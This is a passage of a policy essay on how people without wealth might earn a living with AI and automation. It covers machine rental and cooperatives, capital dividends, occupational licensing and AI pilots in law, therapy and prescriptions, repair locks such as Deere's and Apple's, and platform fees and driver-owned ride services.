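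Makers who can't afford to buy a machine could rent one. If a local workshop charges $25 an hour for its mill, a maker who needs it for ten hours a month pays $250 a month instead of $45,000 upfront, and loses little if the product doesn't sell. Rental works best when people need a machine at different times and are unlikely to damage it, which may be why carts were hard to rent in villages where everyone went to the same market. Rents could rise if AI companies outbid small users for the machines.

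Hire purchase, in which the customer pays in instalments and eventually owns the machine, has stronger evidence behind it than ordinary microcredit. *Asset-Based Microfinance for Microenterprises* (Bari, Malik and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in Pakistan that offered experienced borrowers equipment worth up to four times their previous loan limit. Compared with people offered an interest-free loan at the old limit, these borrowers had larger businesses and higher profits, and their families spent more on food and schooling. They had already repaid earlier loans, so they were probably more capable than most poor people.

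Renting helps much less under full automation. A renter keeps what the product earns after paying for the machine, and competition tends to reduce that to the value of the renter's own work. If a robot can do that work more cheaply, the renter keeps almost nothing. People who cannot earn a living from their labour need to own the machines, or at least receive part of the income from them.

Cooperatives let people own machines together. Thirty members could open the $57,000 workshop for $1,900 each, or start with one machine and buy more from its earnings, as the reader of The Argument suggested. Many French farmers already share tractors and harvesters through more than 10,000 machinery cooperatives. Fakhfakh, Pérotin and Gago, in *Productivity, Capital, and Labor in Labor-Managed and Conventional Firms* (2012), found that French worker cooperatives were at least as productive as similar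 conventional firms.

Worker cooperatives are rare, partly because people without savings have little money to invest and lenders are wary of firms that outside investors can't control. Members also risk losing their jobs and savings at the same time if the cooperative fails. When Fagor, a Spanish appliance maker in the Mondragon group of cooperatives, failed in 2013, the group found other jobs for many of Fagor's members, which a small cooperative in a poor district could not do.

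Taxing capital or owning it publicly could provide income to people who have nothing to invest. Berg and colleagues suggest a basic income funded by a tax on capital, since higher output could in principle leave everyone better off, but they warn that owners can move capital abroad to avoid the tax. A government can also own shares itself. Since 1982 Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025, from a fund built with oil money. Jones and Marinescu (2022) found in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* that the dividend had not reduced overall employment, although more people worked part-time.

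A dividend large enough to live on would need a much bigger fund than Alaska's. At a return of 4% a year, paying each person $1,000 a month takes $300,000 of capital per person, and Alaska's fund holds a little over $100,000 per resident after half a century of oil revenue. Automation could raise the return and make everyday goods cheaper, so a smaller fund might be enough. Countries such as Kenya would find it hardest to build one, because they have less to invest and cannot easily tax robots and data centres that foreign companies own in other countries.

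## Licences, liability and locks on repair

Four kinds of legal barrier can keep someone with the skill, the tools and a willing customer from doing a job. *Occupational licensing* makes it illegal to do certain work for other people without the state's permission. *Liability* makes sellers pay for harm their work causes. *Patents and copyright* give inventors and authors the exclusive right to make or copy something for a number of years. *Technical locks* are software that stops a product from working properly after a repair its manufacturer has not approved, and copyright law often forbids breaking them.

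| Barrier | Selling | Buying cheaply | Doing the work at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Illegal without the licence | Fewer sellers, so higher prices | Usually legal, but nobody can write their own prescription |
| Liability | Legal, but insurance costs the smallest sellers most per job | Adds the cost of insurance to the price | Legal, but the household bears its own losses |
| Patents and copyright | Illegal to sell copies without permission | Higher prices until the right expires | Many countries allow private use of a patented invention; the US has no general exception |
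| Technical locks | Often impossible without the manufacturer's software | Leaves only approved repairers | Often impossible |

Licensing rules mostly leave people free to do work for themselves. A tenant may write to a landlord or answer a lawsuit without a lawyer, and may use a chatbot to do it. A poor person can therefore use AI's expertise at home in many fields where selling it without a licence would be a crime. Locks on repair, however, also restrict owners who want to fix their own equipment.

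### What licensing costs

A little over a fifth of employed Americans hold an occupational licence, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual survey. The share was under 5% in the early 1950s, according to *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (Kleiner and Krueger, 2013). *Occupational Regulation in the European Union* (Koumenta and Pagliero, 2019) estimates the EU share at about 22%.

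Many of these workers are barbers, pest controllers or childminders rather than doctors. *License to Work* (2022), from the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against licensing, covers 102 lower-paid occupations in the US. On average, a licence for one of them requires 362 days of education and experience and $295 in fees. AI can teach a trainee barber much of what the exam covers, but the law sets the number of training hours, however fast the trainee learns.

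Kleiner and Evan Soltas, in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2023), compared states that license an occupation with states that do not. Licensing raised wages by 15% and cut employment by 29%. In an occupation with 1,000 workers earning $20 an hour, that would leave 710 earning $23, and the other 290 would need other work. Customers valued the licensed work more, which made up for about 80% of the higher prices. Workers' extra pay covered only about 60% of what the required training cost them. The method cannot measure the effect in medicine or law because every state licenses them.

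The evidence that licensing improves quality is mixed. A White House review, *Occupational Licensing: A Framework for Policymakers* (2015), found better quality in only two of 12 studies, while prices were typically 3% to 16% higher. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2024), by Chiara Farronato and colleagues, found that on a website for hiring tradespeople, stricter state rules went with less competition and higher prices, but customers were no more satisfied. Satisfied customers may not know about bad wiring behind the wall, however. Licensing has also saved lives where the stakes were high. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), by D. Mark Anderson and colleagues, estimates that deaths of mothers fell by roughly 7% when American states and cities began to license midwives in the early twentieth century.

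### Legal advice in New York

In an American debt-collection lawsuit, a person who does not reply usually loses by default, and the collector can then take money from their wages or bank account. This happens in up to 90% of cases, according to *Federal Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (Getman, 2026). New York has a one-page form for replying. Upsolve, a non-profit, wants to train people who are not lawyers, such as the pastor John Udo-Okon, to give free advice on filling it in. The state treats such advice as the unauthorised practice of law, which is a crime.

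Upsolve sued in January 2022, arguing that the advice was free speech, and a federal judge let the programme go ahead that year. The Second Circuit appeals court overturned that order in September 2025 because the judge had applied too strict a test to the state's rules (*Upsolve, Inc. v. James*, 2025). In March 2026 a new judge, Lewis Kaplan, dismissed the case under the less strict test. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Defeats Debt Counseling Group’s Free Speech Lawsuit* (2026), he reasoned that the state has a substantial interest in protecting the public from incompetent or unethical representation, and that its rules are narrow enough. The Institute for Justice (2026), which represents Upsolve, objects that under this ruling no evidence could show that such a law restricts too much speech.

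The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which is now back at the Second Circuit, according to the Manhattan Institute's *Amicus Brief*. The think tank, which supports Upsolve, says the main question is whether the state must produce evidence that the advice harms anyone. Unless Upsolve wins, its volunteers can't legally give the advice.

The ban does not stop Udo-Okon's neighbours from asking a free chatbot about the same form. It is unsettled whether the company behind the chatbot is then practising law. People who are confident with computers can therefore get help more easily than people who would rather ask their pastor.

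Other states have let in new kinds of provider:

- **Alaska.** Since 2022 people who are not lawyers have been able to advise and represent clients in some cases, after training and under the supervision of Alaska Legal Services Corporation, which helps people on low incomes for free.
- **Arizona.** Legal paraprofessionals, who need a separate licence, can charge for work on matters such as divorce, eviction and debt. Since 2021 people who are not lawyers have also been able to own law firms.
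- **Utah.** A pilot that runs until August 2027 lets organisations test services that the usual rules forbid. It has allowed non-profit workers to advise patients on medical debt.

Even a licence with lower requirements can be too hard to get. Washington State created one for legal technicians but originally required 3,000 hours of supervised experience. In 2020, when fewer than 100 people had qualified, it decided to stop admitting new trainees. The rules are much looser in England and Wales, where anyone may sell general legal advice. The law there reserves only six kinds of work, such as arguing in court, though immigration and debt advice have their own rules.

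### Therapy in Illinois and prescriptions in Utah

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025 through its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. Licensed therapists may use AI for notes, scheduling and similar support, but AI may not talk with clients as a therapist or make decisions about their treatment. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The act covers services offered as therapy, so people in Illinois can still talk to a general chatbot about their troubles, but without the safeguards a purpose-built service might have.

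The ban may keep out useful services as well as dangerous ones. Michael Heinz and colleagues tested a chatbot called Therabot with 210 adults in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025). Among users with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51%, much more than among people on a waiting list. But staff monitored the conversations, which a cheap commercial service might not do, and the trial did not compare the chatbot with a human therapist.

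Utah has made an exception for one company, Doctronic. Since January 2026 its AI system has processed requests to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against the company as long as it follows a contract with safety and privacy protections, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). A patient uploads an identity document and a selfie, chooses a pharmacy and pays $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). The system can renew a prescription for up to 90 days, so a year of renewals for one drug could cost as little as $16, plus the medicine.

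Doctors check the first 250 patients' results. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. At that rate, doctors would disagree with six or seven recommended renewals in every 100 requests. Some of these may be harmless differences of opinion, but nobody would catch the others once the AI works alone. The sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic, so the state has begun an independent review.

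Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the physicians and other clinicians in charge of medical licensing in Utah said the pilot had blindsided them. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also considered whether to require access to each patient's existing health record. Fierce Healthcare reported on the results while the pilot was still in its first phase, with doctors reviewing the AI's work.

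Even if it succeeds, the pilot will help poor people as patients, not as sellers. Doctronic could negotiate a contract with a state government, but a woman who used a similar AI to renew her neighbours' prescriptions would be breaking the law.

### Who pays for mistakes

A seller who needs no licence may still have to pay for mistakes. Suppose one washing machine repair in 5,000 floods a home and causes $10,000 of damage, an average of $2 per repair. A company that does 50,000 repairs a year can expect about ten floods and budget for them. A repairer who does 400 a year has about an 8% chance each year of causing a flood, and the bill could end the business.

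Insurance removes the risk but often has a minimum price. If the cheapest policy costs $500 a year, someone who does 50 repairs a year in their spare time pays $10 a job for protection against a $2 risk. A full-time repairer with a $1,000 policy who does 400 jobs a year pays $2.50 a job.

A seller who uses AI usually remains liable for its mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small seller's insurance may also exclude such mistakes. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

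The EU is shifting some of the risk to software companies. Its new product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by defective software can claim compensation from the company that made it without proving negligence. The rules do not cover lost profits, so they would help a customer or a home user more than a business trying to recover such losses.

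Liability protects customers poorly when the seller has nothing. Steven Shavell described this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A person with $500 can't pay for $10,000 of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to make them careful, and their victim bears most of the loss. Rules that require insurance solve this, but they also shut out sellers who can't afford the premium.

### Patents and copyright

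Patents prevent poor people from making cheap copies of new inventions, such as new medicines and machines, however well AI explains how they work. Patents generally last 20 years from the application, so any that covered the knob on a thirty-year-old cooker have probably expired, and someone can print a replacement with little risk of infringing them.

Designers without wealth may find it hard to protect work they make with AI. The US Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) that prompts alone do not give a user enough control over an image to own the copyright. Others may therefore be free to copy a logo that a designer produced just by describing it to an AI. This also makes copying cheaper for other poor sellers, and adds to the pressure on prices that easy entry to the market already creates.

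American copyright law also forbids breaking a digital lock on copyrighted software, including the software in a tractor. Every three years the government grants exceptions, and the current ones cover repairs to tractors, phones and home appliances. But an exception lets owners break the lock without letting anyone sell them a tool to do it, so a farmer who can't program gains little.

### How a lock stops a repair

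Many modern components hold a digital serial number. In *parts pairing*, the manufacturer's software links that number to one device. If someone fits a replacement screen, even a genuine one from an identical phone, its number will not match. The owner may then get a warning or lose some functions, or the screen may work only until the next software update, according to iFixit's *iPhone 14 Parts Pairing Results*. Only the manufacturer and its approved repairers can link the new part. iFixit sells parts, so it has an interest in the dispute.

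An AI assistant can diagnose the broken screen and guide the owner through replacing it, but it can't supply the manufacturer's approval. Pairing also makes broken phones less valuable as a source of spare parts, which market repairers often depend on.

Apple denies that it blocks other companies' parts. John Ternus, then its head of hardware engineering, said the company needs to know which part is in a device, partly to make sure nobody has faked a fingerprint or face sensor, according to iMore's *iPhone parts pairing doesn't block third-party parts from working*. That is a good reason for pairing a sensor that unlocks a bank account, but a weaker one for pairing a screen. iFixit's *Double Trouble for Repair Monopolies* reports that after Oregon and Colorado restricted pairing, Apple stopped disabling automatic brightness when iPhone 16 Pro owners replaced their own screens. The timing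 suggests that Apple had not needed to disable the feature for security.

### John Deere's tractors

The largest American dispute over repair locks concerns the farm equipment company Deere. Its tractors contain many electronic parts, and some repairs need software that only Deere makes. In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission and several states sued Deere, alleging that it gave the full software only to its own dealers and so forced farmers to wait longer and pay more for repairs.

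Deere settled with the FTC in July 2026. The settlement requires Deere, for ten years, to give farmers and independent repairers the same repair resources as its dealers, including the ability to pair new parts. Deere has until 31 December 2026 to release the functions still missing from its public software. Ferguson (2026) says in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that the price must take account of what farmers and repairers can afford. Deere must also share similar future tools, but only once more than half of its American dealerships have them. The settlement has legal force only once a judge signs it, and the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission v. Deere & Company* still listed the case as pending in late July.

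The FTC's settlement pays farmers nothing for past repairs. A separate class-action settlement would pay $99 million to more than 200,000 customers, and the court will consider approving it on 19 January 2027, according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026). 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* calculates that this is about $395 each after legal fees. Agriland's *Farmer launches objection to John Deere’s $99m ‘right to repair’ settlement* cites an estimate of $190 million to $387 million in overcharges.

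Small repairers may gain the least. When Deere launched its current software in 2025, it charged farmers from $195 a year per machine and independent repair businesses $5,995 a year, according to AgWeb's *Right To Repair Granted?*. A workshop with 200 Deere jobs a year would pay about $30 a job, while a mechanic with 20 would pay about $300. The new duty to consider affordability may bring the price down. *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a WIRED report that the software has only about a thousand daily users so far.

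### What the repair laws leave out

By July 2026, 13 American states had passed repair laws, according to Faegre Drinker's *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (2026). Nine cover consumer electronics, though Kansas's law does not take effect until July 2027. The laws generally require manufacturers to supply parts, tools and instructions on "fair and reasonable terms". Fair Share's *More than one-quarter of Americans covered by Right to Repair in 2026* (2026) projected that at least 35.5% of Americans would live in states with repair laws in force by the autumn.

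Each law has gaps. Only Colorado's covers farm equipment, and New York's exempts home appliances. Oregon, Washington and Colorado restrict parts pairing, as Manufacturing Dive notes, so in other states a repairer may have a right to buy a part that the device then rejects. Texas and Kansas let a manufacturer offer a refund or a replacement instead of repair materials, which may satisfy the owner but leaves the repairer without the work. Most of the newer laws also leave enforcement to the state's attorney general, so a stallholder who can't get a battery can complain but can't sue.

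Time limits matter particularly to poor households, which often own old or second-hand machines. Connecticut requires manufacturers to keep parts and instructions available for five years, and California for seven, for products with a wholesale price above $100. A washing machine whose model went out of production ten years ago falls outside both limits.

The EU's repair directive requires manufacturers to repair certain products within a reasonable time and at a reasonable price, even after the guarantee expires. They may not use contracts, hardware or software to impede repairs unless "legitimate and objective factors" justify it, according to the European Commission's *Directive on repair of goods*. The directive also protects independent repairers' use of second-hand, compatible and 3D-printed parts that meet the relevant legal requirements.

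Member states had until 31 July 2026 to write the directive into national law, but a day before the deadline only a handful had told the Commission they had done so. The duty to repair covers washing machines, fridges, phones and several other products, but not laptops, cars or, for now, vacuum cleaners. Right to Repair Europe's *The Right to Repair Directive* (2026), which gives this account, also points out that the directive does not define a reasonable price.

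Home repairers have fewer rights than professionals. Under the EU's design rules for washing machines, manufacturers must supply parts such as door seals to anyone, but they have to supply pumps and circuit boards only to professional repairers. They can ask those repairers to prove that they are technically competent and insured. A family whose AI assistant correctly diagnoses a broken drain pump therefore has no right to buy a replacement from the manufacturer, although it may find one in a shop.

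### Why customers may need protection

The main argument for licensing is that customers often can't judge what they are buying. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how this can destroy a market. Suppose good legal advice is worth $100 to a customer and costs $60 to provide, and bad advice is worth nothing. If half the advisers are bad and customers can't tell which, they will pay at most $50. That is less than good advice costs to provide, so good advisers leave and only bad advice remains. A licence that keeps bad advisers out could make everyone else better off.

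AI changes this calculation by making advice cheaper and, on average, better. Suppose good advice is worth $100 to a customer. A licensed seller, whose advice is always good, now charges $45, so the customer gains $55. An unlicensed seller using AI charges $30 and is the better choice on average if more than 85% of the advice is good. But if bad advice costs the customer $400, for example through a missed court deadline, that share has to exceed 97%.

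Poor customers need the higher standard because they can't easily absorb a loss. People in debt are also frequent targets of fraud. Law360's *Law Firm Hit With NJ Claims For Alleged Debt Relief Scheme* describes a lawsuit accusing Turnbull Law Group of charging illegal fees and withholding customers' money in an unlicensed debt-adjustment scheme. If the allegations are true, they support licensing debt adjustment, but they also suggest that a law firm isn't necessarily honest.

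The argument for protection is weaker when people would otherwise get no help. The Legal Services Corporation's *The Justice Gap* (2022) found that low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. Imperfect advice from a volunteer can do little harm to someone who would otherwise lose a debt case by default, while a patient on a stable prescription has much more to lose from a bad renewal. It would make sense to allow unlicensed help where mistakes do little harm or the customer would otherwise go without, and to keep stricter rules where a mistake could kill.

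### When rules keep work for people

Some rules may also protect poor workers from machines. New Jersey, for example, does not let drivers pump their own petrol, which preserves jobs for attendants who need little training. A state could similarly require a human driver in every taxi.

Suppose a rule reserves taxi driving for people, and a driver earns $16 an hour for work a machine could do for $6. The rule costs passengers an extra $10 an hour. If the driver could earn $10 elsewhere, the driver gains only $6 from the rule, and the other $4 is wasted. Under full automation, no other job might pay more than $6, because machines would compete for all of them. The driver would then gain the full $10, so the rule would mostly move money from passengers to drivers, though some trips would be lost to the higher price. The case for reserving work therefore becomes stronger as automation spreads,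 but the rule is still a poor way to help if the passengers are as badly off as the driver.

The gain does not always go to the worker. New York City limited the number of yellow taxis by requiring a permit called a medallion, and by 2014 a medallion sold for about $1 million. Many drivers rented one from its owner, who could charge them most of the extra money the limit added to fares. Others borrowed heavily to buy one and faced ruin when companies such as Uber arrived and its value collapsed. A rule protects poor workers better if anyone can do the reserved work without buying a permit or spending years on training. Illinois's ban on AI therapy does not meet this condition because it reserves the work for licensed professionals, although it may still protect patients.

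## Network effects, platforms and reputation

A person without wealth who has the tools, the money to start and the legal right to work still has to find customers. In many trades, customers now look for sellers on a *platform*, a service such as Uber, Amazon or Apple's App Store that brings buyers and sellers together and usually takes a share of what buyers spend. AI can make it cheap to build the software for a rival platform, but it can't supply the buyers and sellers.

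### Two ride services in one city

A service has a *network effect* if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. The effect is *direct* when users want to reach one another, as on WhatsApp. It is *two-sided* when each of two groups wants more of the other, like the riders and drivers on a ride-hailing app.

Large companies have other advantages that resemble network effects. Economies of scale benefit customers only if the company passes its lower costs on to them. Brand loyalty keeps customers through habit or trust, regardless of how many other people use the service. A company with a data advantage has learned from its past users, but a rival with the same data could catch up without attracting any of those users.

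Suppose a city of 400 square kilometres has one ride service with 20 drivers and another with 1,000, and half of each service's drivers are free at any moment. If *n* free cars stand at random points in an area *A*, the nearest is on average about ½√(*A*/*n*) from a rider. That is 3.2 km for the small service, with 10 free cars, and 0.45 km for the large one, with 500. The table assumes that a car needs four minutes to get one kilometre closer to the rider, and that riders value their time at 30 cents a minute. In the last column, 100 of the large service's drivers also use the small service's app.

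| | Small service | Large service | Small service with shared drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free cars | 10 | 500 | 60 |
| Average wait | 12.6 minutes | 1.8 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| Fare | $10.00 | $12.00 | $10.00 |
| Cost of waiting | $3.79 | $0.54 | $1.55 |
| Total cost to the rider | $13.79 | $12.54 | $11.55 |

The small service's fare is $2 lower, but the service is more expensive overall once riders' time is counted. Only riders who value their time at less than about $11 an hour would choose it, so it might suit poorer people.

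Drivers lose too, because they spend those 12.6 minutes driving unpaid to the rider. If a trip takes 15 minutes and the small service takes 20% of the fare, drivers can earn at most about $17 an hour before fuel. The large service could take 40% of its higher fare, and drivers could still earn almost $26 an hour.

If 100 of the large service's drivers use both apps, the small service becomes the cheaper choice for a typical rider, and drivers get $8 instead of $7.20 for the same trip. Riders must also have both apps, or they won't see the lower fare. The large service can discourage drivers from using both apps by paying a bonus to those who complete a certain number of its trips each week. But it would gain little from growing further, since doubling its fleet would cut the average wait by only half a minute.

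### More products, the same number of buyers

On platforms that sell digital products, AI has increased the number of sellers much faster than the number of sales. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and compared those who started using AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With every type of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, coding activity rose by 180%, but developers worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

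The researchers think people slow down the later stages, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They fitted a simple model to the results for autocomplete. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A*, and people put the same effort as before into the next stage, the next stage's output is multiplied by (0.75/*A*³ + 0.25)^(−1/3). Even an unlimited supply of code would therefore raise the next stage's output by only 59%. In the model, autocomplete's 228% increase in lines of code shrinks over five stages to an increase of about 9% in releases, close to the 10% the researchers measured.

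Publishing an app does not by itself bring users. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from 30,000 to 50,000 in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet each month's new apps together received roughly the same number of ratings in their first three months as before. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

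The number of new apps in the App Store kept growing in 2026, reaching about 560,000 in the first half of the year, twice as many as a year earlier, according to an estimate in *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%* (Sellers, 2026). Downloads rose by only 2%, according to *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (Mendes, 2026). If new apps kept the same share of downloads, the average new app got about half as many as a year earlier.

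Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the extra apps were bad or whether good ones went unnoticed. The difference matters to a poor developer, who can improve a bad app cheaply with AI but may have no way to get a good one noticed. Both are probably happening, since many of the solo launches on Product Hunt were short-lived experiments and the time people spend looking for apps has not doubled.

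Buyers have gained more from the increase in new books. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* reports that Amazon received about 120,000 new e-books a month in late 2022 and about 300,000 in late 2025. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel detected AI text in more than half of the books released in 2025. These books were worse on average than the others, but the number of modestly good books also rose. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, by 7% in 2025.

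Small sellers can still have the biggest successes. The number of independent games released each year on Steam, the largest shop for PC games, rose from 5,559 in 2022 to 10,676 in 2025, according to *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026). The three best-selling new games of 2025 were all independent, made by small teams and priced below $20. However, three hits among more than 10,000 games are weak evidence of what a typical developer earned.

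As more sellers enter a market, each becomes harder to find because buyers look at only a few results. If a search page shows 20 products and 1,000 equally good ones compete for those places, each has a 2% chance of appearing. With 3,000, the chance falls to 0.7%. Sellers can buy a place with advertising, but they bid against one another. If a sale brings $4 of profit and one click in twenty leads to a sale, a seller can afford up to 20 cents a click, and rivals with the same costs will push the price close to that. The platform then collects most of the profit from these sales in advertising fees.

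### Reviews and track records

When buyers cannot judge quality directly, they rely on reviews, which new sellers don't have. Suppose half of all new repairers are good and satisfy 90% of customers, while the rest satisfy 50%. A customer who hires a repairer with no reviews has a 30% chance of a bad job. If a repairer has ten reviews, all good, they are almost certainly one of the good ones, and the chance falls to about 10%. If a bad job costs the customer $50, a newcomer has to charge about $10 less than that repairer to compete. After three good reviews the discount shrinks to about $3, but a newcomer with little money may struggle to afford even a few discounted jobs.

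An experiment with real sales found a smaller penalty for new sellers. In *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2006), Paul Resnick and colleagues had an established seller of old postcards sell matched lots under his own name and under new names. Buyers paid about 8% more when they could see his long record.

Early popularity can also lead to more popularity. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let 14,341 people listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants were split into groups and could see how often earlier members of their group had downloaded each song. The hits in these groups were much bigger than among participants who couldn't see the counts, and they differed from group to group. The best songs rarely did badly, but how well the others did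 depended a good deal on luck.

AI may make reviews matter even more by weakening other ways for a newcomer to impress. A carefully written application used to show that a freelancer had read the job description. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied a freelance website that introduced an AI tool for writing applications. Freelancers with the tool wrote better-tailored applications, but tailoring became a much weaker predictor of who got a reply, and employers gave more weight to past reviews. AI also makes fake reviews easy to write. A US rule has banned buying and selling them since October 2024, but they can still be hard to detect.

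One remedy is to help newcomers get their first review. For *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2014), Amanda Pallais hired 952 randomly chosen workers on an online marketplace for a short data-entry job and reviewed their work publicly. These workers later found substantially more work than similar applicants she had not hired. Individual employers have little reason to do this, because they bear the risk of trying an unknown worker while later employers share the benefit. A platform could pay for such first jobs. Letting sellers take their reviews to other platforms would also help, since a driver with thousands of good ratings on one app normally starts with none on another.

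### What platforms charge

The table gives standard American terms in late 2025 for three large platforms.

| Platform | Fixed fee | Share of each sale |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's App Store | $99 a year | 15% for developers who earn up to $1 million a year, otherwise usually 30% |
| Amazon's marketplace | 99 cents per item sold, or $39.99 a month | 15% in many categories |
| Etsy, for handmade goods | 20 cents per listing | 6.5%, plus 3% and 25 cents for payment |

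Etsy's fees on a $20 scarf come to $2.35. If wool and a fair wage for the knitter cost $15, the fees take nearly half of the remaining $5. Amazon would charge $3.99. Advertising and delivery services can cost much more than these fees. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged in a 2023 lawsuit that Amazon takes close to half of a typical seller's revenue once advertising and delivery are included, and that it hides the offers of sellers who charge less elsewhere. Amazon denies breaking the law.

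Courts and legislators have begun to restrict platforms' terms:

- **App stores.** In April 2025 an American judge barred Apple from taking a commission on purchases that users make through links to other websites. An appeals court ruled that December that Apple could charge something, but left the amount open.
- **Ranking.** The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms to favour their own products in search results. It also requires Apple to let developers tell users about cheaper offers elsewhere, and the European Commission fined Apple €500 million in 2025 for restricting this.
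- **Ride services.** Washington State makes companies send drivers a weekly breakdown of their pay for each trip, which has had to include bonuses since July 2026, according to Washington L&I's *Compensation Requirements*. In May 2026 Colorado senators heard evidence on a bill to cap the share of fares that companies keep, as the Colorado General Assembly's *Typed Text of Testimony Submitted* (2026) records.

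If platforms cut their fees, competition may lead sellers to pass much of the savings on to buyers. Lower fees also don't help a new seller appear on the first page of results.

### India's open network

An *open network* is meant to let many companies share the same network effect. India's government-backed Open Network for Digital Commerce (ONDC) has common rules for exchanging messages, so a buyer on one app can order from a seller on another, much as people with different email providers can write to each other. A small app can offer its users every seller on the network from its first day.

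Namma Yatri, a ride service that uses these rules, started in Bengaluru in November 2022 and worked with auto-rickshaw drivers' unions, according to Inc42's *Ola, Uber & The Zero-Commission U-Turn*. It takes no commission. In 2023 it began letting auto-rickshaw drivers pay either 25 rupees (about 30 cents) a day or 3.50 rupees a trip for the first ten trips, while Uber and its Indian rival Ola took 20% to 40% of the fare, according to Outlook Business' *Ola, Uber Challenger Namma Yatri Tops 1 Crore Users*.

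It grew quickly. By April 2024 it had provided 25 million trips, for which drivers had received 4.2 billion rupees, according to the newspaper Business Standard. By mid-2025 the totals were 100 million trips and 16 billion rupees (about $185 million), according to the Indian broker Angel One. That is about 160 rupees a trip, from which drivers had to pay for fuel and their vehicles.

Drivers gain the commission they avoid, which may be less than commission rates suggest. Namma Yatri claimed to have saved drivers almost 190 million rupees in its first year, about 10% of their earnings of 1.89 billion, as Hindustan Times' *Bengaluru auto drivers earn ₹189 crore through Namma Yatri app* reports. At that rate, a driver who takes 1,000 rupees in fares a day would keep an extra 100 rupees, or roughly a dollar.

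Larger rivals copied the idea. Sacra's investor note *Density Decides After Zero Commission* reports that Uber moved its Indian auto-rickshaws to a flat fee in February 2025 and Ola dropped commission nationwide that June, so drivers who had never used Namma Yatri also benefited. But once every app was cheap, drivers had more reason to choose the one with the most riders. Rapido, a private company that also charges drivers flat fees, said in June 2026 that it had 35% to 40% of rides, according to Sacra's *City by city ride-hailing competition*.

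### Services that drivers own

Bharat Taxi is the largest attempt at a driver-owned ride service. Eight national cooperative institutions founded it in 2025. A driver can become a part-owner by buying 500 rupees' worth of shares, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Bharat Taxi* (2026), an Indian government factsheet. The cooperative charges no commission on ordinary rides.

In August 2026 Bharat Taxi had 848,000 registered drivers and 4.4 million customers but provided only 11,106 rides a day, or one for every 76 drivers, according to IANS's *Bharat Taxi app registers 8.48 lakh drivers, facilitates 11,106 daily rides* (2026). Drivers have earned 837 million rupees through it since it began, or about 1,000 rupees ($11) per registered driver. In Pune more than 60,000 drivers have signed up, according to Shukla's *No More Fare Disputes In Pune* (2026), but IANS reports only 632 rides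 a day there.

Registrations are a poor measure of a network because signing up is easy. Riders wait less when more drivers nearby have the app open. Namma Yatri's totals imply roughly 170,000 rides a day between April 2024 and mid-2025, perhaps because it built up enough drivers in one city before expanding to others. Bharat Taxi is also newer and may still do the same.

In Colorado, drivers own a much smaller service that lets them keep about 80% of each fare. About 1,200 drivers have joined, 90 to 100 are available at any time, and together they provide around 2,000 rides a month, according to Hoodline's *Fed-Up Denver Drivers Launch Rebel Ride App To Take On Uber* (2026). A pre-booked airport trip costs about $54, compared with $67 on Lyft, and a driver makes about $35 from a trip between downtown and the airport. Even if every ride paid that much, members would average only about $58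 a month. For now, the service can supplement a driver's income but not replace work on the larger apps.

The cooperative's focus on pre-booked trips is sensible, because a rider who books the day before doesn't need a car nearby when booking. It has also bid for work from the regional transport authority, which would bring regular passengers without a large base of app users. Colorado law also helped by cutting the cooperative's annual permit fee from $111,250 to $16,000, according to High Country News' *Denver rideshare drivers just launched a worker-owned co-op*.

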